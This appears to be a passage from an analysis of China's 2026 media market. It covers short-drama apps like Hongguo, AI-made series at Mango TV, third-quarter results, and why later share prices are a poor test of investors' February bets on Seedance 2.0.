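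Platforms such as iQiyi, which sell subscriptions to full-length series, face competition for viewers from short-drama apps. iQiyi's shares had already fallen in the week of the February rally. By August, 467 million people a month were using these apps, 78% more than a year earlier, according to 朱 and colleagues. One of them, Hongguo, had 430 million users in September, more than ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. Hongguo is free to watch, and its suppliers can use AI to add new dramas faster than a subscription service can commission series.

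钛媒体's *被红果改写的Q3财报季* blamed Hongguo for reshaping the third-quarter results season and described a "winter" for second-tier internet companies, which were cutting costs and betting on AI. But Bilibili, a video site with a young audience, increased its revenue by 8% and its advertising revenue by 20%.

Long-video companies can use the same tools as their competitors. Mango Excellent Media, which runs the streaming service Mango TV, put a full-length AI series, 《后西游记》, on satellite television in prime time with a drug company as its sole sponsor. Eastmoney reported that Mango's AI production system has supported more than 3,900 projects. Full-length series are expensive to film, so AI could save more money on them than on short dramas, but iQiyi and its rivals still have to persuade people to pay to watch.

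### Why the results are a weak test of February's prices

Much of the change in media companies' profits in 2026 had nothing to do with AI video. The combined profit of 66 listed media companies fell 30.6% to 6.73 billion yuan, although their revenue rose 7.0%, according to 中财网's summary of third-quarter results. Three companies' losses on financial investments caused 41% of the fall. Using a different sample, CITIC Securities found that the sector's gross profit, which excludes such investments, rose 6.64%, according to 观点网's *中信证券研报：传媒行业三季度收入同比增4.25% 毛利润增6.64%* (2026). Cinema companies were also hurt by a 40.6% fall in Chinese box-office revenue in the first half.

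The results also can't show what would have happened without Seedance 2.0. COL might have lost more if it had kept filming everything, or less if cheap AI dramas hadn't increased the competition for viewers. Accounting rules count most advertising as a cost immediately, but an app's audience or a drama may bring in money for years. An expanding company can therefore report losses even when its spending will pay off.

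Later share prices reflect news that nobody had in February. Investors who bought Shanghai Film then didn't know about the October subsidies or PineDrama's downloads, so their gain doesn't show that they judged Seedance 2.0 correctly.

IReader's losses make its shares look like a somewhat worse long-odds bet, but they don't prove that buying them was a bad bet at the time. A buyer who gave the company a one-in-ten chance of dominating a huge new market would have expected losses like October's nine times out of ten.
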